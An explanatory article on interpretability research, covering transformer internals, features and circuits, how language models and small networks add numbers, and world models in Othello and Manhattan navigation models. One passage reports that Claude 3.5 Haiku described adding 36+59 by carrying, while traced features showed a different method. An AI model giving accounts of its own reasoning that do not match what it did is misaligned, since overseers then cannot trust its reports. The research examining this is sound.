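# Human-like mechanisms and interpretable architectures in AI models

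## Tasks, mechanisms and the parts of a language model

A mechanism is the series of internal steps by which a system turns an input into an output. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, now match people on many tasks. This has raised questions about their mechanisms, because a system's answers alone do not show how it reached them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists ask whether a model must compute its answers as people do to count as understanding a task. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ask how well people can understand a model's mechanism and whether engineers can build models that are easier to understand.

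Two programs can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. One starts at 1, adds 2, then 3, and reaches 5,050 after 99 additions. The other computes n(n+1)/2 with n = 100, which gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one halving. The formula works because writing the list once forwards and once backwards makes n pairs that each add up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n+1). The programs give the same output for every n, so no one could tell them apart from their inputs and outputs alone. But the loop takes about ten times as long when n is ten times as large, while the formula still needs only three operations. With a small edit, the loop could also add up any list of numbers, which the formula cannot do.

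Neural networks can also behave identically while computing differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes a recurrent network, in which signals loop back, with four noisy units that compute parity (whether a count is odd or even). Its twin is a feed-forward chain, in which signals run one way only. At the moment of response, both networks give each output with the same probability for each input, so no number of trials can help tell them apart. The signal reaches the output through all the other units in the recurrent network but follows a single path in the chain. Recording an interior unit one step before the response would reveal a difference. The paper also proves that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin of this kind for any chosen response time.

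### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what the system computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from four things shoppers expect of a bill, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. Most registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a column exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as wires and transistors.

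A child who adds on paper from right to left may use the same algorithm as a cash register, although the two carry it out in very different physical forms. A loop and a formula that both compute the sum from 1 to n are the same at the computational level but different at the algorithmic level.

Disputes about human-like mechanisms mostly concern the algorithmic level. Any system that adds correctly is human-like at the computational level, and no computer chip is human-like at the implementation level, so comparisons at those levels settle little. But evidence about the algorithmic level is hard to get. Several studies have found that activity inside language models correlates with activity in the human brain, but Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that networks of quite different design all show such correlations, with no agreement on which correlates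 best. Two systems can also pass through similar intermediate states and still transform them by different operations. Errors can be more informative because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio concluded, mainly on evidence from human perception, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth vision.

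In a neural network it is also unclear where the algorithm stops and the implementation starts. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) classify the study of a network's components as implementation, though they accept that the boundary is less clear in neural networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats research on the internals of trained models as the study of representations and algorithms. Anyone who claims that a model adds "like a person" therefore has to say at what level of detail. For example, the model and the person might both work digit by digit, while only the person carries a one from the column on the right.

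### Competence and performance

Competence is the capacity to do a task under fair conditions, and performance is what a system does on a given test. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar from their actual use of language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction in terms of computational capacity, so that researchers can apply it to a machine without first deciding whether the machine knows anything.

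A system can perform well on a task without having the underlying competence. For example, a program that stores the answers to a large set of additions will get full marks on any test drawn from that set, but it will have no answer for any pair of numbers outside it.

Competence can also occur without performance, as in a grammar experiment by Hu and Frank that Millière and Rathkopf cite. One way to test a model is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is the better English sentence. Another is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results, across models of several sizes. A model can therefore answer the question incorrectly even though it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task on top of tracking grammar.

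People can disagree about which test conditions are fair. In one study, people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. A claim about competence always covers more cases than the test did, which is one reason to examine the mechanism as well as the score.

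### How a transformer produces the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Given the unfinished text "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The embedding of "Bridge" is the same in every text, except for information the model adds about the token's position.

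Each token then has its own residual stream, a running list of numbers that starts as the embedding and that the later parts of the model read from and add to. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions. If h stands for the contents of the streams when a layer begins, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, the stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have written so far. This lets researchers ask how much any single part contributed to a result.

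Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that token and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The head then adds a weighted average of the values to the current token's stream, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. For example, heads at "Bridge" can bring in information from "Golden" and "Gate".

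The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one token's stream. It expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple function to each entry (in the original transformer, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero) and shrinks the result back to the original length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates what this makes possible with the Golden Gate Bridge. An MLP can combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into a representation of the landmark and add related facts, such as its location in San Francisco. Attention heads in later layers can then copy the location to the end of the sentence.

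After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The software then draws the next token, here very probably "Francisco", adds it to the text and repeats the process.

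### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents a property of the input. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It became active in response to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to images of it.

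Steering means changing the activations along a feature's direction to change the output. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model described itself as the bridge.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but three features can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, the other two each read −0.5, and a function like ReLU sets those negative readings to zero. When two features are fully on together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, and it would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition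 in large language models a hypothesis, partly because such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough dimensions for every feature.

A circuit is a set of model parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out one behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs predicts C using two kinds of attention head. A head in the first layer writes information about each token into the next token's stream, so the stream at C records that B came just before. At the second B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, matches B against that record, attends to C's position and raises C's logit.

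A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and chooses one answer if the total is positive and the other if it isn't. Researchers prefer simple probes because a complicated one may compute the property itself instead of finding it in the model. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

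Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part of its activity. Researchers replace that part with a fixed value, such as zero or its average, and see what changes. If they ablated the first-layer head in the circuit above, the induction head would have no record to match. They can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, since another part of the model may be able to do the same job.

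### Human-like and readable mechanisms

A mechanism is human-like if it matches, at a stated level of detail, the mechanism people use for the same task. It is readable if people can follow its steps. It can have either property without the other.

| | Readable | Not readable so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | A cash register that adds column by column and carries | A vision-language model that makes the same kinds of error as people when it searches a picture |
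| **Not human-like** | A stored table with the answers to millions of additions | GPT-4 counting the letters in a list |

Engineers can aim for the left-hand column by building a model so that people can inspect parts of its computation, but that doesn't by itself make the model work as a person does. The stored table is as readable as a mechanism can be, yet nobody adds large numbers by looking up the answer in a table.

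The entries on the right are less certain because they rest on behaviour. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, accurately find an object that differs from its surroundings in one striking way. They do worse when the target is defined by a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, and worse still as the number of other objects grows. Ku and colleagues report this pattern, which people also show, and take it as a sign that both models and people process many objects at once, with the features of one object interfering with those of another. This inference from errors describes the processing only coarsely, and the models' internal steps might be quite different from a person's in detail.

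However, the errors of GPT-4, an older model whose weights OpenAI has not published, suggest that it does not count the way a person does. In tests that Ku and colleagues describe, it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, probably because the number 30 appears more often in text. A person counting one letter at a time would not find 29 harder than 30.

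## How language models add numbers, and how people do

All correct methods of addition give the same answers, so addition shows how far a model's mechanism can differ from a person's. People use several methods. Researchers have found quite different methods in small networks that only add, and still others in language models that learned arithmetic from text.

### How people add

An adult can work out 36 + 59 in several ways. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15. Some would round, adding 60 to 36 and taking 1 away. On paper, most people use the column method, as most cash registers do: 6 + 9 gives 5 with 1 to carry, and 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9. This reduces a sum of any length to single-digit additions, but each column depends on a possible carry from the one before.

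The psychologist Robert Siegler showed in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987) that children switch between methods of adding. An earlier theory held that young children start at the larger number and count up by the smaller one, so that 3 + 5 takes three steps from 5. Children's average solution times fitted this theory well. But when Siegler asked children after each problem how they had solved it, they reported using this method only about a third of the time. On other problems they said they had recalled the answer, split the numbers, counted from one or guessed. The smaller number predicted solution times well only on the problems where children said they had counted up from the larger number.

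Averages can mislead in the same way about a model. Researchers who study models can, however, look at the steps directly and change them.

### Adding by rotation

The addition mechanism that researchers understand best comes from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed value p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, 9 + 7 is 4. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to do this for p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got those pairs right and almost all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

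The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour covers 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. Adding the angles gives 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle, and finds the point for the sum with two identities from trigonometry:

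cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 7, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, the point at 120 degrees. In the trained network, the attention and MLP parts approximate these multiplications.

The network then scores every candidate answer c by computing

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

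where the frequency k is the number of turns the points make as the numbers run from 0 to p. The right answer always scores 1, the highest possible value. At k = 1, however, its neighbours score almost as high. At k = 5 each hour moves the point by 150 degrees instead of 30, which puts neighbouring hours far apart but brings some distant ones close together. For 9 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, the scores are:

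| Candidate answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

With k = 1 alone, 4 scores only 0.13 higher than 5, but with both frequencies, no other hour scores more than half as much as 4. The extra frequencies matter even more in the network than in the clock, because with p = 113 and k = 1 alone, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours.

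The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its logits. Nanda and colleagues tested the role of these frequencies by ablation, measuring the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they erased the ten matching directions from the MLP's activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random among 113 answers.

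Those five numbers are no better suited to the task than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies in similar small networks to their random starting weights. Someone who reads 9 + 7 off a clock face does something broadly similar, but without multiplying sines and cosines for five dials at once.

### Adding by averaging

A small change to the network can produce a different mechanism. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on modular addition with p = 59. The first had ordinary attention and learned the rotation method, which they call the clock. In the second, they held the attention weights constant, and the network learned to average the two points instead. Rotation requires multiplying something from one number by something from the other, which attention can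 do when its weights vary with the input.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 (at 270 degrees) and 7 (at 210) lies inside the circle at 240 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 480, or 120, which is 4 o'clock, the sum of 9 and 7 on the clock. 1 and 3 also add to 4, and their midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, at 60 degrees, which also doubles to 120. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices, so the researchers named the method the pizza.

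Averaging loses information when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Midpoints close to the centre are hard to classify too. In the formula for the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 9 and 7 at k = 1, the factor is 0.87, so the right answer still gets the highest score. For 1 and 7, the factor is zero, so every candidate gets the same score.

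The factor depends on the difference between the two numbers, which the rotation method never uses, so researchers can use it to tell the methods apart even when their answers agree. In the network with constant attention, the averaging formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits that each circle produced, and the rotation formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks with only some of their circles. With one circle, the averaging network got 33% of all pairs right, failing when the two numbers were nearly opposite each other on the circle. With three circles, it got 91% right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The rotation network got 100% right with three.

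Networks between the two designs switched abruptly from one method to the other as the researchers varied attention strength or network width. Some ran several imperfect copies of the averaging method in parallel. Whether the two methods count as different mechanisms depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

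### Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and this includes ordinary addition, in which totals don't return to 0 at 113. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "36+59=". They built a substitute for the model's MLP layers from 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than the original neurons, and mapped how active features influenced each other. They then checked such maps by changing activity in the original model.

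The map shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Like many people, the model has memorised the single-digit sum 6 + 9. But it doesn't need to carry the 1 to the tens column, because the rough estimate determines the tens digit. Together, the two paths give the right answer as long as the estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

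Anthropic's researchers tested the separation by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern wasn't perfect. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, whereas the last digit of 6 + 6 would have given 92.

The 6-and-9 feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can therefore use the same memorised sum in text without a plus sign.

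Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had produced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while training separately shaped how it adds. Siegler could rely on children's reports because they agreed with the solution times, whereas Claude's report did not match the traced features. This mismatch was an early sign of a problem that also affects longer written reasoning.

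This evidence comes from a few prompts. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and a map of the substitute model can leave out things the original model does.

### Many small rules or one spiral

Studies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cover many more sums, but they describe their findings in different ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They relied on activation patching, in which researchers save some of a model's activity on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the model's answer moves towards the answer to the first prompt, the saved activity helps determine the answer.

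A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. A neuron is one entry in an MLP's expanded list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other rules concern whether a number is even or its remainder after division by another number. Each rule adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with memorised answers and with an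 algorithm like the column method.

They tested this by removing all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several rules support each answer. More rule neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer less support, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. Some neurons also did not activate on problems that their rule should have covered.

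Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found one geometric method in almost the same models where Nikankin and colleagues found many separate rules. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 81%, 77% and 98% right, respectively. In all three models, the activity for a number resembles a position on a helix, like a spiral staircase. The height represents the number's size, and the angle represents its place in a repeating cycle. There are four cycles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each number is therefore described by nine values, one for size and a cosine and a sine for each cycle. On the cycle of 10, 36 and 56 have the same angle because both end in 6.

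To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then inserted the nine-value helix description of the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the full original activity and 6.1 when they inserted a standard statistical summary that also used nine values. The helix therefore contains most of what the model needs for addition. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the statistical summary.

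GPT-J appears to add with a version of the rotation method. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in later layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices with trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step. They found weaker evidence for a helix for the sum in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

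The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity also repeats with a period of 10, as the helix account would predict. The accounts differ on whether such neurons form a loose collection or work together in one calculation.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that neurons that individually look like separate rules work together, at least in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper identifies 28 neurons in layer 18, 0.2% of the layer's MLP, that matter most for sums. These neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each group add up to an arrow whose angle gives the sum's position in that group's cycle. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 points to 2. Two neurons separate odd sums from even ones, and removing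 just those two made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers. The small cycles sharpen the answer in the same way as the extra frequencies on the clock.

Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24% when all 28 neurons were switched off. It was 86% when only those 28 were left on in the layer's MLP, and most of the new errors involved two large numbers.

The periodic account is incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, and these features don't fit a short list of cycles. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, while the bag of rules was also meant to explain subtraction, multiplication and division. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

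### Do language models carry?

In the column method, each carry has to be worked out before the next digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that by layer 19, probes could detect carries from the ones, tens and hundreds places in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy. But by the same layer, probes could also identify the sum itself. The carries can be worked out from the sum and the two original numbers, so these results don't show that the model used carries to find the sum, as the column method does.

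Patching can test this more directly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that models have separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, which resemble the columns used to add on paper. In one test, the researchers ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the ones circuit's activity with its activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer should change to 582 if the ones circuit also handles the carry, or to 572 if it handles only its own digit.

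Models can also write out the column method step by step, including the carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sets up four-digit sums of this kind in which researchers can change the incoming carry and keep everything else fixed. This lets them study how the model's activations represent a carry as it writes the next column. A model might well use carries when it writes out its work, and rough size and last digits when it answers at once, much as people switch between written and mental arithmetic.

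### General and patchy mechanisms

A general mechanism solves every problem in some range with the same steps, while a patchy one relies on parts that each solve some of the problems. Accuracy alone can't distinguish them, because enough parts can together cover almost every problem.

The rotation network is general, but only for numbers up to 112. It worked on pairs it had never seen, and removing its few frequencies destroyed its performance. The averaging method works unevenly on any single circle but is nearly general when several circles work together, which the researchers discovered only by removing circles. The 6-and-9 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers just one combination of last digits, but it works in astronomical tables and citations as well as in sums.

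The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B provide the strongest evidence of a general mechanism in a language model. Feucht and colleagues asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and only later converts 14 into February. It stores months in a circle, so it could instead have rotated around a circle of 12, as the small networks would.

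The researchers showed this by moving the activity that represents the sum from one kind of question to another. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to unrelated questions about months, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, activity from a question about months made it complete a sum with 14, or sometimes 114. A model that had memorised separate answers about months would have had no number to transfer. The model often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month. On questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the transferred activity still produced the correct sum in 63% of trials.

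Each rule that Nikankin and colleagues found seems to handle only some addition problems, since removing it did the most damage to those problems. Several rules can support the same answer, so the researchers also removed many of the rules that applied to a given problem at once. In Pythia, removing 25 of the neurons that implement these rules from each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

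Both kinds of description can fit the same network. For example, each of the 28 neurons covers only some sums, but together they handle nearly all sums in the tested range. Beckmann and Queloz see the use of such different mechanisms in parallel as one of the main ways models differ from people. People also have several methods, but they generally pick one for each problem.

These results also depend on how a model splits up numbers. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied models that read a number such as 347 as a single token, whereas the column method starts from separate digits. Models that read one digit per token need extra steps to combine the digits and may add differently. The models researchers have traced most closely were released between 2021 and 2024, so the leading models of 2026 might use other mechanisms.

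## Correct answers produced by mechanisms that fail elsewhere

High accuracy on addition can come from one general method or from many partial ones. Researchers have looked for the same difference in models that learned board games, city streets and planetary orbits. Much of this work concerns world models. A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to make predictions, and it represents whatever produces the data, such as the board behind a list of moves. Some models predict almost perfectly but fail when the task changes slightly. Researchers have found it harder to identify which part of the mechanism is at fault than to show that these models fail.

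### A board learned from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data recorded each game only as a list of squares, without any board, colours or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

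Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong in the model's best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the extra layer alone doesn't explain the low error.

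The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75%. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so its colour depends on both the label and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine two yes-or-no facts in this way.

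Both teams also tested whether the model uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer.

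Later work extended the finding to other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compares the internal representations of seven kinds of language model trained on the game, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and presents the results as more direct evidence that models learn to represent the board.

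A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves and it has eight. It has to compute the current board from all the moves at once, and seems to use many local rules to do so. One neuron, for example, responds when a disc has just landed on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. It also applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

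*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough to find them. Editing the board representation still changed the model's late-game moves as expected, so the model probably uses shortcuts alongside this representation.

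### A street map with impossible streets

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Showing that the program does not track the board requires testing many moves ahead.

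Vafa and colleagues built such tests for a model of Manhattan. They turned the start and end points of real taxi rides into routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one on random walks. The next turn that each model rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. The first model also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

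One test used two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The same onward routes should be possible however the taxi got there. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, the random-walk model got 0.50 and the shortest-route model got 0.10. The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

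The models also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced. Vafa later said in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

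This conclusion was wrong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction in the model's activations for almost every intersection. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the activations in one layer. A probe given the model's activations and a legal move identified the next intersection 89% of the time, even at intersections left out of its training.

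They also showed that the model uses these directions to navigate. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one move from the destination but on a different side. The model then chose the turn that reaches the destination from the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they inserted a random intersection. A separate part of the activity represents the bearing of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

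Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model has a good internal map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in superposition, mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. The signal for the current intersection is usually stronger than the others. It weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, a situation that makes up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of Vafa's map test. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location.

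Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups are harmless. The model also stores its recent positions, which helps it recover its current position after an error.

The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. In the hardest detour test, success rose from 63% to 72%, so about three quarters of the failures remained. They also repeated the test with two routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed, the model's activity identified the correct intersection at the end of both routes.

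The models trained on efficient routes are a different matter, as the same measurements show:

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection identified | Routes with no illegal turn | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

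Vafa's diagnosis therefore seems right for the two models that were best at finding short routes. The shortest-route model was also smaller and had far less training data than the others. But the second model in the table was as large as the random-walk model and learned from 31 million routes, so the kind of route probably matters more than model size or the amount of data. A random walk goes down streets that an efficient driver would never use.

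Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. When they forced unexpected moves on Li's model, which had learned from random games, it continued to play almost perfectly. A version trained on championship games failed immediately, but it had also seen far fewer games.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. This law also applies to problems that Kepler's description doesn't cover.

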